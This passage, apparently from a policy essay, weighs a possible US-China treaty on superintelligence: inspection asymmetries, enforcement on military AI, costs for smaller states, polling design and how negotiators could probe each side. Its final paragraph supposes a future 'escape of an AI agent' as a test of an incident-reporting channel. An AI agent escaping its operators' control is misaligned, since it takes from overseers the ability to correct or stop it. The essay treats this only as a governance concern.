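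A limit would be harder to enforce on the Chinese state's own projects. Liao says the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Officials who thought a limit would weaken the army could quietly exempt it, and no independent newspaper or court would be likely to expose them. China also gains influence abroad by offering open models to other countries, so it might be reluctant to accept a rule against publishing the weights of the most capable ones.

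These differences would make inspection difficult to negotiate. China already learns a good deal about American AI from lawsuits, company reports and journalists, while Americans would depend much more on inspectors to learn about Chinese projects. China would probably still demand equal treatment, which would give its officials access to American data centres. They would have less to learn there about compliance than American inspectors would in China, and possibly more about technology. China would also have to consider whether a promise by Trump would survive the next election, so a law passed by Congress would reassure it more than an informal agreement.

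Smaller members would need help to carry out their part of the agreement. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to Chatham House, the major laboratories spend more than that in a week. Few governments could afford even Britain's commitment, so most would have to rely on shared inspectors.

### What voters would accept

In polls cited by Wiblin and the organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence, most Americans favour delaying superintelligence and keeping safety rules even if development slows. In November's elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres, according to KJZZ. Their complaints included noise and pollution, which a treaty on superintelligence would not address.

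These results are weak evidence of whether voters would accept the terms of a treaty. People who want AI to slow down might object to Chinese inspectors in Texas, or to giving up an American lead. Pollsters could test this by asking half of a sample about a ban on superintelligence, and the other half about the same ban with its drawbacks spelled out. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would be unlikely to make support more than about four percentage points lower in the second half. Comparable polls in China would be harder to interpret, since people there may hesitate to criticise government policy.

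### Finding out what each side would sign

Negotiators could learn which obstacle is decisive by changing one term at a time. They might first propose that each country let the other count the chips at its largest declared data centres, without access to model weights or code. If China refused, protecting its models would not be the main reason. If China accepted and the United States refused, the most likely explanation would be that American leaders valued their lead more than they feared Chinese AI or losing control of AI. The United States could then offer chips in return for inspections, to see whether China wanted the chips enough to accept limits on their use.

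The promises of 2026 will provide evidence sooner. A larger agreement will look much more realistic if the "joint guardrails" become a published text that forbids some kind of development and Congress gives officials the power to enforce it. The next escape of an AI agent will test the incident channel. If the government concerned warns the other within hours, each will have some reason to put its estimate of $q$ above one half. If the other government learns about the escape from press reports, that estimate should fall.
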